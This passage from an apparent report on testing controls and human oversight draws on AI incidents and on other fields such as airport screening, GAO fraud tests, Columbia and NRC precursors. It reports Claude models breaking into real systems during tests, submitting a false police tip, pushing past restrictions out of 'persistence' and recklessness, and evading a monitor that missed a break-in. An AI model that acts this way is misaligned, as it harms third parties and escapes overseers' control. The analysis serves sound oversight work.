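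In one incident, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website and claimed it might have information about an unsolved murder. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* adds that Anthropic had told the model never to log in, enter personal data or buy anything, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

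The website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached homicide investigators, which makes this a near miss. Officials did not explain why the tip went to spam, so either a well-designed filter or luck may have stopped it. The police learned of the incident only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after it happened. Anthropic had found it on 28 September, so detection took 72 days and notification took another nine. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

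The false tip came to light 19 days after Anthropic published the result of the wider search. The tip's transcript may have been outside the 481 million. The search may also have missed it, or reviewers may have seen it and judged it too minor to count with the four break-ins. Only the last explanation would leave the search's sensitivity intact. Clubic's *Anthropic coupe l'accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests* reports that the October cases came from a transcript review that had been running since July. ANI's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the review is continuing and that Anthropic will disclose further cases as it finds them.

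### When the log is missing too

A search of old logs can find an incident only if someone kept the relevant records. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in a risk report on 14 August. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons were not working on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. About 50,000 contractors had held 133 million conversations on these platforms.

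The cause was a setting meant only for Anthropic's own staff. It switched off both the filters and their logging, so the conversations never reached any monitoring system. The monitoring record for those 11 months would have been empty whether or not contractors were asking about weapons, so it can't be used as evidence either way.

Anthropic could search afterwards only because the raw conversations had survived elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 5 reviewed them and flagged 1,197 as suspicious, 757 of which came from Anthropic's own teams. Staff read 62 closely and found no clear malicious use. This is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on how well the model picked out the right conversations. Anthropic said the discovery made other unknown problems more likely. Its previous risk report, published in February while the filters were still off, had not considered the feedback platforms as a source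 of risk.

The table sets out the delays in Anthropic's cases.

| Event | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | When Anthropic published it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters and logging switched off | May 2025 to April 2026 | April 2026 | 14 August 2026 |
| Break-in by an early Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 | 9 September 2026 |
| Three other break-ins | From April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 30 July 2026 |
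| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 9 October 2026 |

### Other organisations

Like Anthropic, OpenAI learned of an event late. One of its agents was active on the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, but this came to light only in August. After press reports, Google confirmed in September that an event had occurred in a May test of its Gemini model, though its staff may have known earlier.

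METR has also searched its own tests. In a security update on 31 August, METR (2026) said that an initial scan found "no evidence" of agents hacking third parties, and it promised more detail later. The modest wording is appropriate, since Anthropic could have made a similar statement after its own initial scan about the overlooked transcripts, one of which contained a break-in.

### The revised explanation

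Anthropic also changed its mind about why the break-ins happened. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). It said the models attacked real systems because they believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything they could reach was part of the simulation.

On 9 September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written. It now attributes the incidents partly to two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

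Much of the new evidence comes from resampling, in which researchers restart a model from a chosen point in the transcript, sometimes after editing what it sees, and check whether it acts differently. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. When researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence that the internet was real was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, which had recognised that its target was a real company, responded better. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

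In July, Anthropic cited the research model's decision to stop its attack as a hopeful sign that newer models behave better. When researchers reran the model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack in most cases. The original decision may therefore have been luck, and reviewers can't tell from a single transcript of a near miss how reliably the model would stop again.

The revision keeps the first cause and adds another. Anthropic still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. It found no sign that the models had pursued their own goals or tried to hide their actions, and it could not identify a single root cause in their training. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post on the blog thezvi, repeats Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were best understood as a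 result of the misconfiguration, then later backed away from that account.

The explanation affects where an organisation should search next. If the open connection had been the whole cause, Anthropic could have closed it and searched only the tests that were supposed to be offline. If the models' behaviour contributed, similar events could occur wherever a model meets an obstacle while it has internet access. The October cases fit the second explanation better because they arose in ordinary web tasks. Most also involved what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. However, Clubic reports that in many of these cases Anthropic had given the model ambiguous or even impossible instructions, so they are not clear evidence about the models alone.

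### What the company says in its defence

The four break-ins happened in tests that Anthropic ran without the safeguards that protect its released models, to measure what the models could do without them. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) notes that OpenAI's tests had also run without such safeguards. Anthropic says that the released versions would have blocked the behaviour. It replayed the three main incidents through one set of its current filters, which would have stopped all three. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* adds that cybersecurity tests are unusually likely to produce such behaviour, because they reward persistence and creativity in getting round obstacles. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often Claude would do the same for an ordinary customer.

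The searches were also voluntary. Anthropic stopped its tests on the day it found the first warning signs, published the incidents within a week, and urged other developers to do similar reviews. A developer that had never searched would have an empty record, so ranking companies by the number of incidents they disclose would be a mistake. A regulator or customer who punished Anthropic for its four entries would give every other developer a reason not to search.

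Even so, Anthropic chose which transcripts to search and decided which events were severe enough to count. Its agreement with METR lets an outsider check some of those choices. METR can examine the transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November 2026, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that the report covers the company's use of AI in research and is separate from the investigation of the incidents. METR does not appear to have published findings on the four break-ins by that date.

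## Testing whether a control works

A look-back search finds errors only after a control has let them through, and it cannot find errors that left no trace. An organisation learns more by testing whether the control stops known errors, or by checking the control's work directly.

### Design and operation

A control can fail because its design is bad or because people run a good design badly. The PCAOB requires auditors who rely on a control to test both. They test the design by checking whether the control could prevent or detect the errors that matter if competent people with enough authority ran it as prescribed. They test the operation by checking whether such people run it that way.

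Suppose the benefits agency's nightly comparison skips every applicant who has no tax record, such as a school-leaver. It will always miss an extra zero in that applicant's income, even if it runs perfectly. This is a design fault, and the agency has to rewrite the rule. If the rule is sound but caseworkers clear the flags without opening them, the fault is in the operation, and rewriting the rule won't fix it.

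Faults in a running control can be hard to notice. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes an automated audit that stopped running without raising a failure, and a report that calculated its pass rate only from the checks that produced a result. If two of ten checks crash and the other eight pass, such a report shows 100%. The developer came to distrust tests that merely passed, and so recreated the failures the tests were meant to catch and confirmed that the tests then failed.

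Evidence that a control is operating also goes out of date. Auditors need it for the whole period in which they rely on the control, so a test in March is not enough if the comparison crashed in October.

### How auditors rank tests

The PCAOB lists four kinds of test in order of the evidence they ordinarily provide, from least to most.

| Test | What an auditor might do to test the caseworkers' review |
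|---|---|
| Inquiry | Ask caseworkers how they review refusals |
| Observation | Watch a caseworker review some refusals |
| Inspection of documents | Check that each file contains a dated and signed review |
| Re-performance | Review the same refusals independently and compare the results |

Asking staff how a control works (inquiry) provides weak evidence because they tend to describe the procedure in the manual. The PCAOB never accepts inquiry alone as sufficient. Observation is better, but people may take more care when an auditor is in the room. A signature on a review doesn't show that anyone did it carefully, since a caseworker can sign 50 in ten minutes. Only re-performance, in which the auditor repeats the review, checks whether it reached the right answer.

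Many claims about human oversight of AI rely on the weaker tests or on none. Srivastava proposes counting human involvement as a control only after someone has measured how well the reviewers detect deliberately planted errors at a realistic workload. This stricter rule is still untried. If the reviewers cannot block or reverse a decision, the claim of oversight fails however many errors they notice.

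### Seeded cases

A seeded case is a known bad case that testers deliberately put through the system. The benefits agency could submit applications from fictitious people who qualify for a benefit, each with an extra zero in the income. The testers know the right answer for each application, so they can count the errors that the controls miss, which go unnoticed in ordinary operation.

Seeded test cases should enter the review process where real cases do. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, points out that human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which staff read about 50. A test that gave seeded cases directly to staff would skip the stages that filter out almost all transcripts.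 Pistillo and colleagues, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, propose spreading seeded flaws across all the work of a company's AI agents and counting those that both monitors and people miss.

Covert tests of the US health insurance marketplace show how much it matters where a test enters the system. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, applied for subsidised insurance in the names of people who did not exist. GAO (2015) reports that the marketplace approved 11 of 12 phone or online applications, including 7 for which GAO had withheld required documents. GAO also reported that, a year later, 8 of 10 fictitious applications failed the online identity check, but the federal or state marketplaces still approved all 10. Someone who tested only the identity check would have concluded that it stopped 80% of fictitious applications.

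Part of that problem was the control's design. The Washington Times (2015) quotes GAO's finding that the contractor's staff who verified documents were not trained as fraud experts and had no anti-fraud duties, so they could have done everything asked of them and still approved a fictitious person. GAO repeated the exercise for 2024 and 2025, and the marketplace again approved nearly all of the fictitious applicants. GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025) cautions that the tests are illustrative and cannot be generalised, so the share approved does not estimate how often real fraud succeeds.

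Counting only the errors a reviewer catches can make someone who rejects everything look effective. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends that organisations separate four outcomes: the reviewer corrects an error, accepts an error, needlessly changes a correct output, or passes an unclear case to someone else. Testers therefore need to include correct cases as well as incorrect ones.

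Overseers must also be able to act on the errors they notice, and do so quickly. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how far it reduces harm, which depends on both spotting the problem and intervening effectively. Pistillo and colleagues cite an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. At the benefits agency, a seeded case should count as caught only if someone stops the refusal letter before it is sent.

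### What 60 seeded cases show

Suppose the agency submits 60 seeded applications over a year and its controls together stop 51. The estimated effectiveness is 51/60, or 85%. With only 60 cases, the 95% interval is wide, from about 73% to 93%. Four times as many cases with the same success rate would narrow it to about 80% to 89%.

With 200 hazardous cases a year, that means about 30 wrongful refusals, and the interval allows anything from 14 to 53.

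Suppose the incident record for the same year is empty. If staff recorded each of the 30 wrongful refusals with probability *r*, the record would average 30 × *r* entries, and the chance of an empty record would be exp(−30 × *r*). If staff recorded half of the refusals, that chance would be about 3 in 10 million. The chance of an empty record falls below 5% once *r* exceeds about 0.1, so the agency probably records fewer than one in ten of the errors that get past its controls. At the most favourable end of the interval, with 14 wrongful refusals, the limit on *r* is still only about 0.2.

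Once the test shows that the controls miss about 15% of hazardous cases, the lack of recorded incidents is evidence that the agency is bad at detecting its own errors.

This conclusion depends on the figure of 200 hazardous cases a year. If only 20 arrived, about 3 people would have been wrongly refused, and the empty record would be just about consistent with perfect recording. The agency can check the figure against its log of real errors caught. Controls that stop 85% of 200 hazardous cases should produce about 170 confirmed catches a year. If the log contains only 40, either far fewer hazardous cases arrived or the controls stop a far smaller share of real cases than of seeded ones.

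### Blind re-decision

Seeded cases reveal only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. To find others, the agency can take a random sample of decisions that passed its controls and ask experienced staff to decide them again. These staff must not see the original result or the software's recommendation, because knowing the first answer tends to bias people towards it.

The method needs very large samples. Suppose the agency re-decides 3,000 randomly chosen cases and finds no error. By the rule of three, the error rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, which is 200 wrongful refusals a year. That equals the total number of hazardous cases, so the result is only weak evidence that the controls stop any of them. If the true number is 30 a year, the sample would contain no wrongful refusals about 64% of the time. The 60 seeded cases are a much better test of the controls because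 all 60 are hazardous, whereas 3,000 ordinary applications include about 3 hazardous cases.

The agency can get a tighter limit for the same amount of work by sampling only refusals, since every wrongful refusal is among them. If it refuses 30,000 applications a year and finds no wrongful refusals in a sample of 3,000, the limit drops from 200 wrongful refusals to about 30. That sample would not detect wrongful awards.

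The second decision may also be wrong. If the experienced staff would miss half of the wrongful refusals, the limit doubles. *Beyond accuracy* notes that the human labels it used to measure correctness are judgements and may be mistaken. It also warns that agreement between configurations of one model family is not independent evidence, which is a reason not to use the agency's model, or a closely related one, for the second decision.

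Random sampling is worth the expense because it can find errors that no automated check can detect. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of payments in the main US food-benefit programme and counts how many jurisdictions would reach a target for reducing errors. When the AI caught every error of the types it could detect, reviewing only the cases it flagged brought 21 jurisdictions to the target. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised that to 25, even when the AI caught only 60% of detectable errors. These results come from a model with assumed detection rates, but the same reasoning applies generally, because improving a check does not help with types of error it cannot detect.

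### Comparing outcomes with the control on and off

Testers can measure a control's effect by running the same cases with it switched on and switched off, provided nothing else differs between the two runs. Seeded cases scored at the end of the process don't show which control produced the result, and neither does a blind sample.

In a hypothetical example from Srivastava, harm follows 12 of 40 failures (30%) without the control and 1 of 80 (1.25%) with it. At those rates, the control prevents about 96% of the harm. But the counts are small, so Srivastava divides the highest plausible rate with the control by the lowest plausible rate without it. The result is 0.41, so the cautious claim is that the control reduces harm by 59%.

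Switching off a control for real applicants would harm some of them, so the agency should normally use seeded cases in a copy of the system. It could also hide the nightly comparison's flags from caseworkers for a month while another team holds back every flagged letter. The caseworkers would then see errors that the comparison usually removes, and the agency would find out whether their review catches many of these errors or almost none.

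Testing each control alone can still mislead. Suppose one control misses 10% of hazardous cases and another misses 20%. If their failures are independent, 2% of hazardous cases get past both, causing 4 wrongful refusals a year. If they tend to miss the same cases, up to 10% could get past both, causing 20 wrongful refusals a year. Srivastava recommends assuming that failures may be related until a test with both controls weakened shows otherwise.

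### Replaying past events

An organisation can test its current controls on records of earlier failures. Anthropic did this with the first three break-ins that its log searches uncovered. One of its filters, auto mode, checks each action before a model carries it out. It would have blocked 66% of the actions by Mythos 5 and 55% of those by Opus 4.7, but only 7% of those by the unreleased research model. Anthropic suggests that the research model's transcript looked unusually like a normal security exercise, which the filter has instructions to allow.

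Replay also lets testers change one thing at a time. The monitor that missed the Mythos 5 break-in flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When researchers removed the model's written reasoning but kept the actions, it flagged about 50%. This showed that the monitor could recognise the attack itself, which a pass or fail result would not have revealed.

A control can pass a replay by reacting to a cue that other attacks might lack. The cybersecurity filters that would have stopped all three break-ins triggered almost at once, probably because the instructions openly described an offensive exercise. Another attack could begin with innocent instructions, so Anthropic also scored the actions without the instructions. Each filter flagged more than 40% of the turns in every transcript, which is better evidence that the filters work.

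Replaying a recorded event doesn't show what the AI would have done after being blocked. When researchers let Mythos 5 continue after a block, it often tried something similar and was blocked again. Three events are also too few to estimate a rate. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) used a much larger set of 265 software changes that had introduced security flaws. It also included the repaired versions, which show whether a reviewer raises false alarms about good code. One AI reviewer, Grok 4.6, found 207 of the flaws. All the reviewers together found 242, and none of them found the other 23.

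A replay can only include failures that somebody has already discovered. The agency could replay last year's refusals that appeal panels reversed, but those cover only people who knew how to appeal. Refusals that nobody contested may involve different errors.

### Airport screening in 2015

By 2015, terrorists had not brought down a US airliner since September 2001. Attackers are so rare that the record could have been the same with weak airport checkpoints, so it did not prove that the checkpoints worked.

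Auditors from the Department of Homeland Security tested airport checkpoints by trying to get prohibited items through them. The department's inspector general called the results "disappointing and troubling" in his testimony to Congress, *TSA* (Roth, 2015). The auditors had no special training, and the results were consistent across eight airports of different sizes. The exact rates are classified, but *TSA Chief Notes Progress After January's Passenger Screening Debacle* (Government Executive, 2015) reports that screeners missed 95% of the items, according to a leaked figure.

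The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, had reason to expect this. Roth told another hearing that the agency's own covert tests had produced very similar results, according to Defense Daily. The test results were not public, unlike the reassuring record.

The TSA was already using a narrower kind of seeded case. Pistillo and colleagues note that it projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray displays to measure how often they notice. The auditors tested the whole checkpoint, and Roth attributed the failures to technology and procedures as well as human error, with some layers of security "simply missing". The projected images could not have revealed a missing layer, because they test only a screener's attention to the display.

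Roth also reported that checked-bag screening was no better in 2014 than in 2009, despite spending of more than $550 million in between. Neither the amount spent on a control nor a clean record measures how well the control works.

### Human reviewers and planted errors

Many organisations present a human reviewer as their last control, so it matters how reviewers respond when the machine's recommendation is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in medicine, describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The experimenters had deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main set wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but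 still misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

Newer experiments have found smaller effects in other tasks. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made an identification, saw advice from an AI system and could then change their answer. After seeing wrong advice, 9.0% of the general public and 3.9% of cadets at the US Military Academy switched to the wrong answer. Committing to an answer first may partly explain why so few switched. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends that reviewers in real reviews also record their own judgement before they see the machine's.

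The effort it takes to disagree with an AI system also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked an AI system's labels. Participants were less likely to correct wrong labels when a correction took extra work. An agency should expect its caseworkers to correct fewer wrong refusals if they can confirm a refusal with one click but must fill in a form to overturn it.

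Reviewers' confidence is a poor substitute for testing whether they catch errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes user studies in which people who checked the work of AI agents missed small errors with large effects. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, so a survey of their confidence would have overstated the display's benefit.

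AI companies have tested their automated monitors with planted failures, in some cases with Apollo Research's help. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers who work behind those monitors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes a simple warning sign to use until such tests exist: a reviewer who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not checking its work.

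### Seeded cases that are too easy or too obvious

People who plant errors to test a control tend to plant visible ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had made by deleting information rather than inserting a mistake. Litvak does not know how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers.

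An extra zero is also easier to notice than a missing form about a dependent child. Suppose 40 of the agency's 60 seeded cases were extra zeros, all of which the controls stopped, and the other 20 were omissions, of which they stopped 11. The total is still 51 of 60. But if half of the real hazardous cases are omissions, the controls stop only about 78% of hazardous cases, and the agency wrongly refuses 45 people a year instead of 30. The agency should therefore model seeded cases on past errors, report the result for each type, and weight the types by how often they occur.

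Reviewers may also recognise a test. Pistillo and colleagues think such tests plausibly overstate detection in real use, because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. Unusually frequent errors can reveal the test, or at least keep reviewers more alert than usual. The mammogram readers saw a wrong suggestion in 30% of the main set, whereas the benefits agency receives one hazardous case in 1,000 applications.

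The agency can spread the 60 test cases thinly over a year and vary when they arrive, much as the PCAOB tells auditors to work unpredictably and sometimes unannounced. Afterwards it can ask caseworkers which cases they suspected were tests. If they recognised 10 of the 51 they stopped, the agency should discard those 10 and report that the controls stopped 41 of 50, or 82%. These measures reduce the bias but don't remove it, so the result is best read as an upper estimate of how the controls perform on an ordinary day. If the controls perform worse than the estimate, the true number of wrongful refusals is higher, which strengthens the argument that the agency records few of them.

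The agency also needs a separate exercise to see how caseworkers cope when a faulty form field sends them hundreds of errors at once, because sixty cases spread over a year will not test that. Pistillo and colleagues describe an emergency that produces 5,000 flags for a team that reviews 50 a week. At that pace, the team would need almost two years to clear them.

### Tests that do harm

As Anthropic's break-ins showed, a test can harm outsiders if nobody confirms that it is isolated. An agency that tests in a copy of its system should first check that the copy cannot send letters, make payments or alter real records.

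Some tests have to run on the live system, where a fake claim submitted as a test can take a caseworker's time from a genuine applicant or trigger a payment. InsuranceNewsNet's *ACA marketplace allowed possible fraud through fake enrollees, GAO says* reports that 18 of GAO's fictitious enrollees still had coverage in September 2025, at a combined cost of more than $10,000 a month in tax credits. GAO was monitoring them, but an agency that lost track of its test cases could run up similar costs by accident. One person outside the tested team should keep a list of every test case, withdraw each one before it has any outside effect, and remove them all from the official statistics.

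If a test cannot be made safe, the agency should not run it, and should say that the control remains untested.

### A statement to replace "no incidents"

An organisation that has done this work can publish something much more informative than a record with no incidents. Srivastava offers a good rule for reporting the risk that remains: give an upper bound or openly decline to give a figure, but never imply that the risk is zero by leaving it out. The benefits agency's statement might read as follows.

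> In 2026 our system decided 200,000 applications. We estimate that about 200 contained an income error that would have caused a wrongful refusal unless a control stopped it. To test the controls, we submitted 60 fictitious applications with such errors, without warning staff. The controls stopped 51 of them (85%, with a 95% interval of 73% to 93%), so we estimate that we wrongly refused about 30 people. The number could be as high as 53, or higher if real errors are harder to catch than our test cases. We also re-decided 3,000 randomly chosen cases without looking at the original results and found no errors, but that result alone is consistent with up to 200 wrongful refusals a year. Our incident record for 2026 is empty. Given the test results, we probably record fewer than one in ten wrongful refusals, so we do not treat the empty record as evidence that our controls work. These figures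 cover only income errors under the software and rules in force during 2026. We have no estimate for other kinds of error and do not assume there were none. We will repeat the tests by June 2027, or sooner if we change the software or the controls.

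## What a near miss shows about the controls

Between tests, an organisation can also learn from its near misses, because each one shows how the controls performed in a real hazardous case. But people can draw opposite conclusions from the same event. Some may conclude that the system coped, because something stopped the error before it did harm, while others may look at how far the error got and conclude that the system nearly failed.

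An opinion piece on the public-sector website Apolitical describes a British example from July 2026. Submissions to the High Court on behalf of the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) in an extradition case had cited two legal authorities that do not exist. The CPS said generative AI might have been the immediate source, but blamed a failure to check the citations properly. Staff carried the invented authorities from one document to the next, and nobody noticed them at the permission stage. Someone spotted them before the main hearing, and they did not affect the outcome.

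The CPS apologised and reviewed 78 other cases that the same lawyer had handled. That review could show whether the lawyer had repeated the error, but not whether colleagues working the same way could make it. The piece argues that nobody had designed the earlier stages to catch invented authorities, so the lack of harm is weak evidence that the process works.

### Control or chance

The right conclusion depends on what stopped the error and how many controls were left. If the benefits agency's online form rejects an income with an extra zero, the system has worked, and the nightly comparison and the caseworkers' review are still in reserve. If a clerk pulls a refusal letter out of the post because she knows the applicant, all three controls have already failed and only luck prevented the harm.

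Many near misses fall between these extremes. When a caseworker stops an error that the form and the comparison both missed, one control worked and two did not. The event proves that those two can fail, but not that they fail often, since even a comparison that stops 90% of errors misses one in ten.

The near-miss log is also poor evidence that the caseworkers catch errors reliably. It contains only the errors they caught, so it would show a perfect record whether they caught 95% of the errors that reached them or 5%.

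### Experiments on how people judge near misses

Psychological experiments suggest that people tend to treat a lucky escape as a success. Most of this research comes from one group, which uses "near miss" more narrowly than this report does, to mean a good outcome that depended on chance. The results therefore apply more directly to the clerk and the envelope than to an error that a working control stopped.

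Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a space project. Each participant read one version of the story, in which the manager's decisions led to success, a near miss or failure. In the near-miss version, a design flaw caused a problem after launch, but the spacecraft still worked because of its chance alignment with the sun. Participants rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, but their ratings of the manager whose mission failed were significantly different.

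Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change what people do next. Participants operating a simulated Mars rover had to decide whether to drive in dangerous weather. All of them received the same failure data, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. In one version of the task, described by Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen in a 2011 *Harvard Business Review* article, a severe sandstorm was almost certain and had a 40% chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. About three-quarters of the people who knew that the rover had survived earlier storms drove on, compared with 13% of the others.

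Some change of mind could be reasonable. Suppose engineers think the chance of a storm wrecking the rover's wheels is equally likely to be 40% or 10%, which averages 25%. If the rover survives three storms, they should lower that average to about 17%, because survival is more likely if the risk is 10%. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that this kind of reasoning did not account for the effect. People felt safer after a near miss, but they did not necessarily lower their estimate of the probability of failure.

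*Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) found the same pattern with natural disasters. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that professional risk experts as well as members of the public bought less flood insurance if they had previously escaped damage by chance, and some bought none. Participants who had escaped this way were also less willing to evacuate when a hurricane threatened.

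The way someone describes a near miss can change how people respond to it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) compared two descriptions, using scenarios about a cruise, a household facing a hurricane, and an oil rig in the path of a storm. Chance prevents the harm in both, but a "resilient" near miss is described as a disaster that did not happen, and a "vulnerable" one as a disaster that almost happened. In *Close encounters*, Dillon explains that people took fewer precautions after a resilient near miss, but that information about the harm that almost occurred counteracted this.

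Peter Sandman, a consultant on risk communication, points out that people who heard about a vulnerable near miss were only about as likely to take precautions as people who heard about no near miss. A good description seems to prevent false reassurance without adding much caution. For the benefits agency, "two controls missed the error and only the caseworker's review was left" is less likely to mislead than "the caseworker caught the error", which is accurate but reassuring.

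### Evidence from outside the experiments

Most of these experiments used written scenarios or simulations, so they do not show how large the effect is when people's own homes or jobs are at risk. Evidence from other settings is mixed.

*Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* (Dolan, 2019) reports on a study of pilots that supports the original finding. The pilots judged the quality of a decision partly by how the flight ended, and they interpreted the events behind a close call much as they did those behind a good outcome.

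Airlines as organisations do better, at least sometimes. *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (Claims Journal, 2015) covers a study of American carriers by Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley. The airlines became safer after accidents and after near misses with an obvious danger, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning. This fits the distinction between vulnerable and resilient near misses, and the evidence comes from real safety records rather than scenarios.

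Some field evidence conflicts with this. Dillon cites research on two hurricanes in 1996. Many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the earlier unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in their decisions about whether to leave. A near miss may even make house buyers more cautious. Bakkensen, Ding and Ma cite a study of a county that narrowly avoided a disaster, where the price of homes in flood zones fell 19% relative to other homes nearby.

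These findings do not refute the experiments. A house buyer can look up a flood map, and a hurricane that devastates a neighbouring county is hard to dismiss. A wrongful refusal that a clerk happens to stop is much less dramatic, so an agency has more reason to expect the complacency seen in the experiments. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that over-reliance on AI is growing and that severe failures may be too rare to correct it.

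### Foam strikes before the loss of Columbia

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia shows how people can mistake a long series of near misses for evidence of safety. On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle's fuel tank and hit the left wing, making a hole in the heat shield. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas entered the wing and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven astronauts.

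Foam had come off the tank on more than 60 flights, over four-fifths of those for which usable pictures exist. The shuttle's original specifications did not allow debris to hit it at all, because the heat shield was fragile. But shuttles kept returning with damage that technicians could repair, and managers came to regard foam strikes as a maintenance problem. In October 2002, a large piece from the same part of the tank hit one of the booster rockets on another flight. Managers asked for an analysis, but it was unfinished when Columbia launched.

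The safe returns were some evidence that a typical strike was survivable. But by the rule of three, 60 flights with foam loss and no disaster rule out only a risk above about 5% per flight, or one flight in 20. Engineers could have done that calculation before the accident.

No control had stopped the earlier strikes from doing worse damage, either. Nothing stood between the foam and the wing, so the damage depended on how big the piece was, how fast it was moving and where it hit. Luck may also have saved the shuttle Atlantis in 1988, when debris from a booster damaged more than 700 heat-resistant tiles and knocked one off completely. The missing tile happened to cover a thick metal plate, which may have kept the heat from burning through. Atlantis landed safely, but the debris could have knocked off a tile that had no such plate beneath it.

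### How the US nuclear regulator scores an event

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) runs the Accident Sequence Precursor Program, which calculates how close events at nuclear power plants came to core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and is damaged. The NRC does not treat an event as safe just because luck prevented damage. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the NRC set up the programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The first major report, in 1982, covered events from 1969 to 1979. The programme is still running, and the NRC published the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* in June 2026.

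Analysts start with a model of the plant that gives the usual failure probability of each pump, valve and generator. They mark everything that failed during the event as failed. Equipment that worked keeps its usual failure probability, because it might fail the next time. They then use the model to calculate the probability that core damage would follow.

The programme uses two kinds of score, and the choice depends on what happened:

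- If something disturbed the plant, such as a loss of power from the grid, the score is the conditional core damage probability. This is the chance of core damage given that disturbance and any failures that came with it.
- If safety equipment was out of order but nothing had yet called on it, the score is the increase in the probability of core damage over the period when the equipment was unavailable.

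The NRC counts an event as a precursor if its score is at least 1 in a million, and as a "significant precursor" if the score is at least 1 in 1,000. At some plants, it raises the lower threshold for disturbances to keep routine ones off the list. A disturbance at one of these plants must score at least as high as a standard disturbance there, in which the reactor loses its normal cooling but all its safety equipment is in order.

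The score for broken equipment is useful because it does not depend on an accident happening. The NRC's list of precursors for 2024 includes an emergency diesel generator at the FitzPatrick plant, meant to supply power if the grid fails, that leaked oil through a failed gasket. The condition lasted 195 days. A record of accidents would have shown nothing unusual, but the plant had less protection during that time than its operators intended.

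Precursors are far more common than accidents. An older NRC report lists 138 over ten years. The last significant one the report records was in 2002 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid and left only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. Although the lining held, the event was scored as one of the most serious in the industry's recent history because so little protection was left.

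### Scoring near misses at the benefits agency

The benefits agency can use the same method on a much smaller scale. Suppose the form check stops half of the 200 hazardous cases in a year, the nightly comparison stops 90% of the remaining 100, and the caseworkers stop half of the last 10. Five applicants would then wrongly lose their benefits.

An error that passes the first two controls therefore has a 50% chance of ending in a wrongful refusal, so its score is 50% whether or not a caseworker catches it.

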